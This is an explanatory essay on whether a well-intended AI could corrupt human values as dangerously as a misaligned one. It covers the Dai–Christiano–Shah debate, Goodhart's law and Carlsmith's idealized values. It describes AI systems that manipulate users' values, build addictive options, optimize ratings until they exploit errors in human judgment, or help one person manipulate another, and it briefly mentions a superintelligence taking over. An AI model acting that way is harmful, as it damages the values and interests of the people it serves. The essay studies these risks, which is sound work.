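# Whether a well-motivated AI could endanger humanity's future by corrupting human values, as much as a badly motivated one

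## The claim and the terms it uses

Research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence has mostly dealt with the danger that people will build very capable AI systems whose goals conflict with their own. A smaller body of writing considers the possibility that an AI sincerely tries to help people but leaves them with worse values than they would otherwise have had. In 2018 Wei Dai, a regular contributor to online discussions of AI safety, judged the existential risk ("x-risk") from well-motivated AI corrupting human values to be "comparable" to the risk from badly motivated AI, and put each at "higher than 20% conditional on superhuman AI within 20 subjective years".

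Dai wrote this in a comment under "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He added that he was not sure how to argue the point with Christiano. When Christiano asked for the positive case, Dai said he had arguments, but that the two of them had discussed the matter before without getting close to agreement. Dai was therefore stating a judgment without giving his reasons, which have to be gathered from his other comments and posts. Christiano also sketched one version of the case to explain where he doubted it.

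### Reading the claim

In this debate, a well-motivated AI tries to do what the people it serves want. A badly motivated AI pursues goals that its users and developers do not share. Value change means any change in what people care about, good or bad. Value corruption is a change that is bad by some stated standard, such as what the person would endorse after careful reflection. Christiano disliked the word "corruption" because he thought it suggested a sharper distinction than anyone can draw and made listeners think the speaker wanted human values to stay fixed.

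The 20% is a conditional probability: Dai said that the chance of ruin by this route exceeds 20% if superhuman AI arrives within the stated time. Christiano had put the chance of it arriving by then above one in three. At exactly one in three, a conditional risk of 20% would add about 7 percentage points to the overall risk, and futures in which superhuman AI arrives later would add more.

Both figures are also lower bounds. Risks of 25% and 80% would both be "higher than 20%", so the word "comparable" adds information that the numbers don't contain. Dai gave no ratio, but he probably meant that the two risks are of the same order of magnitude, since he was answering Christiano's view that work on value corruption is perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

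Dai took the phrase "20 subjective years" from the Christiano comment he was replying to, and neither of them defined it there. Elsewhere in the exchange, Christiano measured subjective time in generations and by the amount of change that shifts values. This suggests that subjective years measure thinking and social change rather than calendar time, so many could pass in one ordinary year if AI sped up research and culture. The ambiguity has a limited effect on the comparison because the same condition applies to both risks. A different reading would shift both estimates and leave open whether they are close.

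### Two meanings of "alignment"

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He meant this as a statement about motives, and he admitted that it is imprecise, partly because nobody knows quite how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to a machine. His model is a human assistant who tries hard to serve H but may still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. If the assistant goes out to buy apples, thinking that H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. The assistant fits the definition on what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, which requires only trying to do whatever H wants, but not on the *de re* reading, because buying apples is not in fact what H wants.

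Value corruption falls outside alignment by the same logic. Suppose H asks an AI for help with an ethical question. The AI offers the argument it rates best, but the argument is wrong, and H lives by it from then on. The AI was trying to do what H wanted. Christiano wrote that an aligned AI can make moral and psychological errors, and that fixing them belongs to alignment only insofar as it is part of getting the AI to try to do what H wants. In his terms, knowing more would make this AI a better assistant but no more aligned.

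Christiano explained later in the exchange that by what a person "wants" he meant some hard-to-define idealization of their wishes, not simply whatever they ask for at the moment. On that reading, an AI that correctly predicted the corruption, classed it as a harm and went ahead anyway would no longer be trying to do what H wants, so it would be badly motivated. A well-motivated AI could do such damage only if it failed to predict the change, failed to class it as harmful, or could not stop it.

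The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization, used the term before Christiano did, and in a wider sense. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". *AI alignment* (2015), an entry by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online reference work Arbital, described the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". The revised entry defines AI alignment as the whole research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. Yudkowsky's *Total alignment* reserves a stronger term, "totally aligned", for an agent that can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, where "value" stands for whatever people really do or really should value. An AI that ruined its users'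 values despite good intentions would not count as aligned under either version of the *AI alignment* entry, because both define alignment by whether running the system turns out well.

MIRI itself used "alignment" in more than one sense. Soares (2017), then its executive director, told an audience at Google that the problem was aligning AI with "operators' goals", which is close to Christiano's sense. Christiano said that he took up the word in 2017 after Rob Bensinger suggested it in an email discussion with MIRI staff, and that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted inside his narrower definition. In support of that definition, he drew on the Arbital entry's image of pointing an AI in a direction, as one points a rocket. Dai noted that the entry also covers questions such as how quickly an AI might gain capability, which have little to do with direction.

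The argument over the word "alignment" was also about priorities. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used Christiano's definition to divide the work into getting an AI to try to do what people want (motivation) and making it good enough to succeed (competence). He thought the urgent problem was motivation, because a system that tries to do what people want will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Dai found the division useful but objected to putting motivation first. Helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation fell under competence, so the ranking implied that this work could wait. He also worried that someone who knew MIRI's definition and then heard cautious optimism about Christiano's work on alignment might conclude that the whole problem of making AI turn out well was easier than Christiano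 believed.

Dai estimated that about 20 people were working full time on AI motivation, and he knew of no one working on value corruption. As a rule of thumb, he thought staffing should be proportional to risk, so even a risk ten times smaller would justify two researchers. Christiano accepted roughly that ratio. He also said he should not have justified his definition by calling the problems it excluded "much less urgent", since a definition is a poor way to settle what people should work on, but he still believed motivation was the most urgent part.

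It is harder to show that the definition caused the neglect. If Christiano was right about MIRI's work, researchers were already concentrating on motivation before he narrowed the word. The topic did stay small under the name Dai gave it, *Human-AI Safety*. About seven years after his 2018 posts, the tag page with that name on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of the field, was still a stub, and Dai had written all four posts at the top of its list. This is a crude measure, because related research, such as work on AI persuasion, can appear under other labels.

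Dai's claim makes sense under Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, because an AI can meet that definition and still corrupt human values. Under the broad definition, an aligned AI that corrupts human values is close to a contradiction in terms. Participants in the exchange came to call an AI that meets Christiano's definition "intent-aligned", whatever else might be wrong with it.

### Existential catastrophe without deaths

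*Existential* risk also has a technical meaning. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes it as a risk that could curtail humanity's long-term potential. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who did much to establish the concept, also define it by lost potential, and their definitions include some futures in which people survive. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had.

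A loss of value on that scale need not involve any deaths. A large, rich and peaceful civilization could spend the rest of history on pursuits that its members would have found worthless had they thought the matter through, and they might no longer wish to reconsider. Even if they were content, the definition would apply if most of what the future could have held were permanently lost. They might also find the catastrophe hard to recognize, because they would judge their situation by their changed values.

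Under this definition, a century of bad values from which people recover is not an existential catastrophe, however much harm it does, because the loss is not permanent. Neither is a lasting change that makes the future only slightly worse. This matters when comparing Dai's and Christiano's numbers, because Dai spoke of the risk of a catastrophe, while Christiano often spoke of the share of the future's value that a problem destroys on average. A guaranteed loss of 20% of that value and a 20% chance of losing all of it have the same average loss, but only the second can end in an existential catastrophe.

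### Four ways for values to go wrong

Dai's comparison concerns accidental corruption by a helpful AI. For example, a user asks for a more enjoyable game, and the AI, trying to please, designs one so absorbing that the user gradually stops caring about anything else, which neither of them intended.

A different problem arises when one person uses an AI to change another person's values. In Dai's example, an AI is aligned with Alice, who sees something to gain by manipulating Bob. The AI's good motives toward Alice don't protect Bob, and may make the AI more willing to help her manipulate him. So "well-motivated" always means well-motivated toward somebody. But Alice intends the change in Bob, so this is a problem of misuse and conflict, which Dai listed separately from unintended corruption.

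The other danger in the comparison is an AI with bad goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* summarizes a well-known version of the argument, from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to this argument, current training methods leave AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high reward. The world that would best satisfy those drives is basically valueless by human standards, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it. Such a system might manipulate people's values along the way, but only as a means to its own ends.

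Values also change without AI. Christiano mentioned the pressure to stay competitive, which can push a society toward whatever values keep its economy and army strong, whether or not its members would endorse them on reflection. He concluded that value corruption "isn't really a problem about AI at all", but one of many problems that AI affects. Dai agreed that new addictions and disruptive technologies would arrive anyway, but he worried that AI would by default speed up their arrival more than the understanding of how to handle them.

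Christiano's point makes the boundary of the subject unclear, since only the damage that AI adds should count toward the comparison, and how much it adds depends on the baseline. Dai explicitly used a world with no AI as his baseline. He said an aligned AI might make things worse than in that world while still making them better than in a world with only unaligned AI.

### What "comparable" requires

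For the two risks to be comparable, sincere help must be able to damage what people care about. There must also be a standard for calling the result corruption, because people change their values for the better too, sometimes with help. The AI must fail to prevent the damage, although its users would presumably want it to do so. The damage must become permanent and be large enough to destroy most of the future's value. All of this together must be nearly as likely as catastrophe from bad goals.

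The claim is demanding. Suppose that bad goals ruin the future in 20% of the scenarios Dai had in mind. To match that, corruption must ruin the future in a quarter of the remaining 80%. This requires four steps: a route to corruption, the corruption itself, a failure to prevent it, and permanence. If each step is equally likely once the earlier ones have happened, each needs a probability of about 71%. Christiano made a similar point when he called the case for worry "kind of conjunctive" and proposed looking at several lines of argument to find the steps that most of them share. If there were several separate routes to corruption, each could be less likely. With just one route and a 50% chance for each step, the risk from corruption is 5%, a quarter of the risk from bad goals.

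## How a helpful AI could damage a person's values

Dai's short 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* explains in little more than a paragraph why he expects sincere help from an AI to corrupt human values by accident. He supposes that human judgment of value shares two well-known weaknesses of machine-learning systems, and he lists ways a well-meaning AI could trigger them.

### Why human judgment might fail as machine judgment does

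A machine-learning system learns to judge from examples, and it can fail when conditions differ from those it learned in, a change researchers call distributional shift. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns to recognize insects from natural photographs. The model may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background, because it has learned to associate foliage with insects. The original photographs could not reveal this mistake because insects and foliage nearly always appeared together in them.

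An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a normally reliable system judge badly. Typically, someone takes a picture that the system classifies correctly and keeps altering it in whatever direction pushes the system towards a wrong answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that this matters even if the system works on ordinary pictures, because the search exposes an error the system already had. People may think they have trained a machine to recognize birds when it has really learned some "squiggly alien set" of images, which includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

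Dai then applied this to people, who also learned to judge under limited conditions. Evolution and upbringing shaped their reactions in a world where nobody could copy a mind or buy a permanent good mood. Dai saw "no reason not to expect" similar problems in human value functions, meaning whatever in a person judges how good a situation is. Even an aligned AI could trigger these problems unless its designers somehow prevented it.

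This wording puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks people are exempt, but an analogy alone is weak evidence. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, added that human values don't extrapolate well. He pointed to the many different answers people give to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. This disagreement shows that judgments diverge in odd cases, but not which judgments are wrong or what "wrong" would mean.

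Christiano asked what the analogy added to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by their own idealized standards. He thought few people disputed that fact, and he expected the details of the problem and the possible solutions to look quite different from those in machine-learning security. Dai replied that the analogy had changed his estimate of how common the failures are. He had thought of human errors as something like software bugs, which turn up in rare edge cases, but now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, surrounded by a lot of bad behavior.

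If human errors are like rare bugs, an AI could change the world a great deal and run into few of them, but if people are sensible only in a small range of situations, almost any large change would take them outside it. As *humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* points out, people seem rational to themselves partly because they consider only a tiny slice of the actions open to them. That people mostly manage their lives well therefore counts little against Dai, because a good record inside that slice is poor evidence of how well or badly they would do outside it. Christiano agreed that people might have critical failures of judgment in situations they can't comprehend, and he called his remaining disagreement with Dai, over priorities, mild.

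### Power and novelty that outrun moral development

Dai worried that AIs could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development would fall behind. In a separate discussion, he gave the example of someone who is playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? Does saving the creatures first help, and does it still help if the player never intends to restart them? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy?

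The player's moral instincts come from dealing with people and animals, which nobody can save, pause or duplicate. When a person dies, their experiences stop, they never come back, and the world loses someone unique. These always happen together, like the insects and the foliage, so the player has never had to work out which of them makes death bad. In the game, one can happen without the others. Dai pointed out that refusing to switch the game off isn't a safe default either, because if switching it off is right, leaving it on could waste resources that might have created more value elsewhere.

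He also suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world and not directly to the world. If the player can't form a model of what the creatures are, the player's values have nothing to apply to, and any judgment about them may be close to arbitrary.

A helpful AI would add to the problem mainly by making such computers arrive sooner. If they took three generations to arrive, philosophers, courts and parents would have time to argue about the creatures. With AI doing the engineering, the player might get the computer this year just by asking for it.

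A single wrong judgment about the creatures leaves the player's values intact. It could lead to corruption if millions of players switched such games off every night and gradually came to feel that the creatures don't matter, because that attitude suits the habit. This is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology that the machine-learning analogy doesn't support.

### Options that part of a person cannot resist

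Suppose a widower asks an AI for company in the evenings. The AI remembers all his stories and never gets tired or bored, and he is happier than he has been for years. Eventually he finds his friends slow and demanding by comparison, and he stops returning their calls. His wish for easy company and his concern for his friends both used to make him spend time with them. The AI now satisfies the wish so well that the concern no longer has much influence on what he does. Dai expected AI to produce options that are irresistible to "some parts of our motivational systems", like stronger versions of today's addictions to video games and social media.

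However, a person can be addicted without their values being corrupted. A smoker who wishes he could quit still has the same values but fails to act on them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, borrow a definition of addictive social media use that mentions an uncontrollable motivation to use it and spending so much time on it that other important areas of life suffer. Someone who meets that definition may hate using social media. The widower's values have changed only once he no longer minds losing his friends.

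The Alignment Newsletter gives the extreme example of a "hedonic paradise" in which everyone is on recreational drugs all the time, without side effects. Shah thought it unlikely that people there would check whether this was what they had wanted. Pleasant cases may therefore be more dangerous than unpleasant ones, because people made miserable by an addiction have a reason to ask for help, and a well-motivated AI would presumably respond.

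### A search that finds errors in people's judgment

A retired teacher wants to give away her savings and asks an AI to find the project she would care about most. The AI invents a thousand projects, predicts how highly she would rate each one, and offers her the one with the highest predicted rating. The AI isn't trying to fool her, but a project can rank first either because it is excellent or because she overrates it, and an AI that relies on her ratings can't tell which. Dai worried that AIs trying to work out what people most want or like could "in effect be searching for adversarial examples" on those people's value functions. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may already be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that evaluates how much people's actions help others.

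A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the size of the search matters. The options' true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one option in 740 is worth more than 3. The teacher rates 999 options in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the other by 100 points, whatever its true value. The AI offers her whichever of N options she rates highest.

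If she overrates none of the N options, she gets the best one. The chance of this is 0.999^N. If she overrates exactly one, she picks it, because no accurate rating comes near 100. Its true value is 0 on average. If she overrates several, she picks the best of those.

For N = 100, she has a 90.5% chance of overrating nothing. The best of 100 options is worth 2.51 on average, so the cases with no overrated options contribute 2.27, and those with two or more add less than 0.01. For N = 1,000, the chance of overrating nothing falls to 36.8%. The best of 1,000 options is worth 3.24 on average, so the cases with no overrated options contribute 1.19, and those with two or more add 0.18, for a total of 1.37.

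| Options searched | Best available | Chosen, with rare large errors | Chosen, with small common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 | 2.90 |

The last column describes a different person, who misjudges every option slightly. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and are independent of the options' true values. This person gets about 89% of the best available value no matter how many options the AI searches. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives the same pattern for independent noise, where the real gain is a fixed fraction of the measured gain. That fraction is 80% here, so as the AI searches more options, the person is more disappointed but also gets more real value.

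The teacher is the better judge by everyday standards. Nine in ten people who tested her on 100 ordinary options would find no error, and she does better than the other person when the AI searches 10 or 100 options. When it searches 1,000, she does much worse than the other person, and worse than she would with 10. Her good record in ordinary life is therefore a poor guide to how she will fare when a machine searches widely on her behalf.

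The example is mild in that her errors are unrelated to true value, so her expected result never falls below 0, the value of an option picked at random. At worst, her search is wasted. If the options she overrates were also bad ones, worth −10 on average, her expected result from 1,000 options would be about −5. Addictive products may be like this, since the features that make them attractive can also make them harmful.

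The expected value falls to a minimum of just under 0.9 at around 2,500 options, then slowly recovers because the AI starts to choose the best among many overrated options. Searching a million options would serve her about as well as searching a thousand would serve someone who made no errors.

### What the theory of over-optimization adds

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, often phrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured score as the sum of true value and error, and prove results about how true value changes as the required score rises. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors are independent of true value and their tail is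 sufficiently heavier than that of true value, selecting for very high scores ends up no better than not selecting. If independent errors have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value keeps growing. The teacher's results eventually recover because her errors never exceed 100 points and so have no heavy tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They find that normally distributed errors in the measure are almost harmless. If the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors far more common than a bell curve does, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top-rated options. Their rough rule for such cases is that a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal is safe only for choosing the top 14% of options, and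 that choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which the worst options have the most extreme errors and the harm from over-optimization has no limit.

It isn't known which kind of error people make about value. As a rough machine counterpart, Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which are systems trained to score text as human raters would. Across tens of thousands of sampled texts, the scores were broadly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring only if errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think they are not, and that this explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that pushing such scores too high reduces true quality. In one of their examples, a judge makes large errors about middling options and none about very good or very bad ones. The errors have light tails and average zero, but as the required score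 rises, the options that pass come almost entirely from the middling group, and selecting harder never gets beyond it.

Researchers disagree about how bad the usual case is. Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximizing a flawed objective, unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information. But it also proves that an agent with limited capabilities can improve on the present even with an imperfect objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stronger optimization doesn't always make things worse, because the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. Together these results show that Dai's worry is coherent, but they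 don't show that human judgment is flawed in the dangerous way.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the gap between measure and goal as a property of the measure, "not the optimizer's intent". If a kind AI and a selfish AI both maximize the teacher's ratings, they pick the same project. Good motives could help only by making the AI rely less on her ratings.

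A bad choice doesn't necessarily change a person's values. The teacher may waste her savings and still care about the same things as before. If living with the choice does change her values, her next ratings will reflect the change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a very simple simulation in which an algorithm's recommendations alter what a user prefers, and the strong form of Goodhart's law appeared. They concluded that testing an algorithm on a fixed set of data would miss this because it leaves out the algorithm's effect on the user.

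### Arguments that are persuasive but wrong

A doctor on a hospital ethics committee asks an AI whether the wishes of patients with severe dementia still matter morally. The AI gives her the best argument it can find, which has ten steps and concludes that they don't. She checks each step but misses a mistake that the AI also missed, and from then on she gives those wishes less weight. Dai thought that AIs could produce moral and philosophical arguments like this one at people's request. Of the routes to corruption he describes, this is the most direct, because the conclusion the doctor accepts is itself a new value.

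Long arguments are prone to this kind of failure. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A reader who finds every step convincing may be far more confident than that. The selection problem can make this worse. If the AI drafts many arguments and shows the doctor the one she is likely to find most convincing, any mistakes in it will tend to be those she is worst at noticing.

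A mistaken moral argument is also hard to detect afterwards, because a moral conclusion can be checked only against other moral judgments. In discussing deliberate manipulation, Dai pointed out that it is easy to measure whether someone has accepted a view but much harder to tell manipulation from useful information. An AI that learns from its users' reactions faces the same problem, because those reactions show clearly what persuades people but are much weaker evidence of what is true. Experiments can measure how persuasive AI is, but a strong effect wouldn't by itself show corruption, since good arguments are persuasive too.

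### Whether explicit reasoning can catch the errors

Shah thought Dai's analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason slowly and explicitly. He expected quick value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but he wasn't convinced that this applied to explicit reasoning, which includes some awareness of what one does and doesn't know. The doctor might notice that the argument is leading to a strange conclusion and refuse to follow it.

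Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and opportunities for discussion with friendly people. But he said it can often be wrong in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever reach correct judgments this way.

Shah also pointed out that, historically, explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to those they trained on. The difference is real, but it may be smaller than it looks, because much of that success came in fields such as engineering, where people can test their ideas and correct mistakes. Researchers also found the classifiers' failures by running search algorithms against them, which nobody has been able to do as thoroughly to a human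 mind. On balance, Shah agreed that there are probably arguments that affect human reasoning the way adversarial examples affect machines.

Another participant, cousin_it, held almost the opposite view to Shah's. He thought that reflection is unsafe and that instinct keeps it in check, as when someone's grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people but they feel that this is wrong. Dai answered with the example of the creatures in the game, where instinct isn't based on any relevant experience. Dai later decided that intuition and reasoning should serve as safety checks on each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree.

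He saw several ways for this arrangement to fail. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as often happens when people reason towards a conclusion they already want, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Even when the check works and a person feels confused about their values, it isn't clear what the safe decision would be.

Two checks give more protection when they make different mistakes. Suppose intuition and reasoning each miss one bad argument in 100. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad argument in 10,000 gets past both, but if both miss the same arguments, one in 100 still does. Dai asked whether anyone had tried making different kinds of machine-learning system check each other. Shah recalled from conversations with other researchers that adversarial examples tend to carry over from one deep-learning design to another, so combining several designs mostly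 doesn't help. He added that some methods outside deep learning seem more robust. If human intuition and reasoning share weaknesses as the deep-learning designs do, having both adds little safety. If they don't, an AI would have to search through more arguments to find one that passed both.

This is why Dai thought the checks might work against other people much of the time but still fail under heavier optimization. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which people had exploited such weaknesses in others. These examples show that the checks can fail even without AI. They are weaker evidence about well-motivated AI, because the people behind them were mostly trying to win converts. A helpful AI puts similar pressure on human judgment only if it selects what to offer by how much people like it or how convincing they find it. The dispute is therefore partly about how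 AI systems choose what to offer, as well as how well people resist such pressure.

People may recognize that their values have misfired only after the damage is done. A former cult member may see clearly what happened to him after giving the cult ten years and all his money, and the doctor may find the flaw in the argument long after the committee has changed its policy. One commenter on Dai's post overlooked this delay in arguing that there was no problem worth solving. The commenter reasoned that if people can never recognize the situations in which their values misfire, a solution is impossible, and if they can, as with social media addiction, they are already immune.

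Shah said his objections to Dai's posts were about solutions, and that he did not dispute that the problems exist. It is less clear how large the problems are, and Dai asked psychologists for research that would provide "some empirical evidence as to how much of a problem it really is".

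## When a change of values counts as corruption

One objection to calling a change in someone's values corruption is that a person's values can't be wrong by their own standards. Someone who has come to care only about chess will think a life of chess is good, and may ask what right anyone else has to call it a loss.

Shah ran into this difficulty when Dai asked him how likely AI was, by default, to cause an outcome as bad as an existential catastrophe but without human extinction. Dai's example was that AI development might corrupt or freeze human values in a way people would enormously regret if they found out what their "actual" values were. Shah mostly declined to answer because he was confused about what "actual" values are. He would put the probability above 90% on some definitions and at about 0% on others.

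### A probability that depends on a definition

For the high figure, Shah imagined that people's actual values are exactly what they would settle on after one specific kind of reflection, which they may not know about yet. Almost any future would fail to match values defined that narrowly. For the low figure, he mentioned the extremes of moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts hold independently of people's attitudes. If nothing beyond people's attitudes could make their values mistaken, there is no independent standard that a future could fail to meet.

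Dai asked whether Shah stood by 0%, since an AI could still learn values very different from people's own. Shah replied that he had accidentally answered a different question. His estimate left out cases where an AI pursues one goal, people want another, and the two conflict. This makes his answer more relevant to Dai's 2018 claim, because it covers roughly the risk from AI that isn't badly motivated.

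Suppose someone gives the demanding definition a 25% chance of being right and the permissive one 75%. Their estimate of the risk is then above 22%, which exceeds the 20% in Dai's claim. If they give the demanding definition only a 5% chance, the estimate falls to about 5%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment on AI persuasion and still differ widely on the risk because they disagree about the definition.

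The high figure also depends on the assumption that a near miss would lose most of the future's value, since otherwise missing the exact target would not be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks many slightly different sets of values would lead to nearly equally good futures can accept the demanding definition and still expect things to go well.

One example shows how the possible standards differ. A forester plants oaks that nobody will fell for 150 years, because she cares about the people who will be alive then. One autumn she asks an AI whether she has any good reason to care about people who don't exist yet. The AI gives her the arguments it considers best and answers her questions honestly, without trying to change her mind. By spring she no longer cares about future generations, so she clears the oaks, plants spruce that she can sell in her lifetime, and feels no regret. If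 nearly everyone had conversations like hers and nobody changed back, humanity might stop protecting its future.

### Present values

By the simplest standard, a change of values is corrupt if it leads the person to pursue things they would have condemned before the change. The forester would have been dismayed in autumn to learn what she would do in spring, so by this standard the AI corrupted her values, however honest its arguments were.

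One participant in an online discussion of value change defended a strict version of this standard. On this view, people have some basic values they should never want to lose, and healthy change affects only their ideas about how to serve those values. If the forester switches from oak to beech because of a tree disease, she still values the same thing.

Judging a change by the values someone already has would work well for a machine whose goal is written down in one place. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses Clippy, an imaginary robot whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers could make Clippy far more intelligent, then check its code to confirm that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such code to check. Their beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together, and there may be no fact about which of their values are basic.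 One of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, feels a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail and wishes she didn't. Her present values include both the desire and her disapproval of it, so they don't clearly settle whether losing the desire would be corruption.

The forester may be divided in a similar way. In autumn she cared about future generations, but she may also have wanted to accept the conclusions of good arguments, whatever they were. If so, judged by her earlier values, she reached a bad result in a good way.

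The main problem with this standard is that it treats any loss of a basic value as corruption, including changes that people are later proud of. A man who grew up despising foreigners and now regards them as his equals has given up something he once cared about. His earlier self would have been as dismayed by the change as the forester's.

### Values after reflection

A natural repair is to ask what a person would value after thinking carefully. Carlsmith calls the philosophical version of this idea "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after some idealizing procedure. The procedure might give them full information, make them more empathetic, or have many copies of them debate the question for years. "Because" here means that the outcome of the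 procedure makes things valuable, rather than revealing an independent fact about what is valuable.

Shah leaned towards a permissive form of this view. He would count as good whatever he decided through a "reasonable" reflection process, and he thought several different processes would qualify. He even allowed for values that no such process would have produced, because they arise from strange situations that exist only once there is superintelligent AI. He excluded goals that an AI had "incorrectly" persuaded him to adopt, but applying that exception requires a way to tell correct persuasion from incorrect.

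Dai disagreed strongly and thought this was likely a crux between them. He asked Shah to read two articles that he considered convincing contrary evidence, and to imagine what the people in the first would have done with AI that could bind them to a decision or modify their minds. Shah broadly accepted the articles' claims. He said he had meant his standard to apply to his own reflection, and was much less certain about what happens when many people interact.

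By the reflection standard, whether the AI corrupted the forester's values depends on what she would have concluded after careful thought. If years of study would have led her to lose her concern anyway, the AI only sped up the change. If she would have found a flaw in the arguments, the AI corrupted her values.

It is hard to decide which kind of reflection counts. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist might call the book brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards, so it is unclear whether careful reflection includes reading it. The same question applies to the forester's winter of arguments. The order in which she learns things may matter too. She might lose her concern if she studies the arguments before her first grandchild is born, but keep it if she studies them afterwards.

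Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure. One is to pick a procedure that seems best for anyone, such as giving people full information. But a person with full information would be an alien creature. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

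Another option is for people's present attitudes to determine how they should reflect. People may have conflicting attitudes about that too, and some would choose a procedure that fixes their beliefs early and keeps them ignorant. If their present attitudes are the final standard, nothing can show that this choice was a mistake.

The remaining option is the procedure that people would choose after reflection. This is circular, and it makes approval far too easy to get. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also convince them that their new values were right. So the forester's lack of regret is almost no evidence that her new values are better.

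The standard is still useful despite these problems. Carlsmith thinks that different procedures may agree about a great deal even if they don't fully converge. He can't plausibly imagine a version of himself that wants to devote all available resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. If nearly every reasonable procedure would reject a change, people can call it corruption without first agreeing on the right procedure. A change that led a civilization to spend the rest of history on one absorbing game might well be corruption by this standard. The forester is a harder case, because reasonable procedures could disagree about her. An estimate of the risk is therefore firmer if it leaves out cases like hers, but also lower.

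A commenter on the essay suggested reflecting in small steps, each approved by the person as they were before it, and starting with obvious improvements such as removing the danger of extinction. The commenter admitted that even the early steps involve value judgments, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith found this a reasonable way to proceed. He concluded in the essay that no imagined future self has final authority, and that people partly create their values by choosing whom to trust. If he is right, there may sometimes be no fact, independent of such choices, about whether someone like the forester was corrupted.

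### Moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, a change corrupts a person's values if it takes them further from the truth. If future generations don't really matter, then the AI corrected a mistake in the forester's values. If they do matter, it corrupted her values, even if the best possible reflection would have led her to the same ones.

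It is hard to know what the moral truth is. Carlsmith doubts that there are moral facts beyond the natural world, partly because he sees no good explanation of how human beliefs would come to match them. Dai was much more agnostic and thought this was only weak evidence against realism, since there may be an explanation that people aren't yet clever enough to have found. He suggested that idealizing subjectivism might be a placeholder. People who were once confused about mathematics could have said that they should believe whatever an ideal version of themselves would believe about it, and then dropped that account when better ones were found.

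The same disagreement lay behind an exchange between Dai and Christiano about how to describe the problem. Christiano described it in terms of people's preferences about how their values evolve. For example, someone might want their values to change through experience and discussion, and an AI could fail them by letting those values change in some other way.

Dai objected that this description assumes moral anti-realism and makes failure sound less serious than it might be. If people have true values, a universe devoted to something else is a terrible loss, but if they only have preferences about how their values evolve, not everything is lost, because the universe still ends up serving values that are theirs. He preferred to ask how people could design and use AI to prevent the corruption of human values, especially corruption that AI development causes or worsens.

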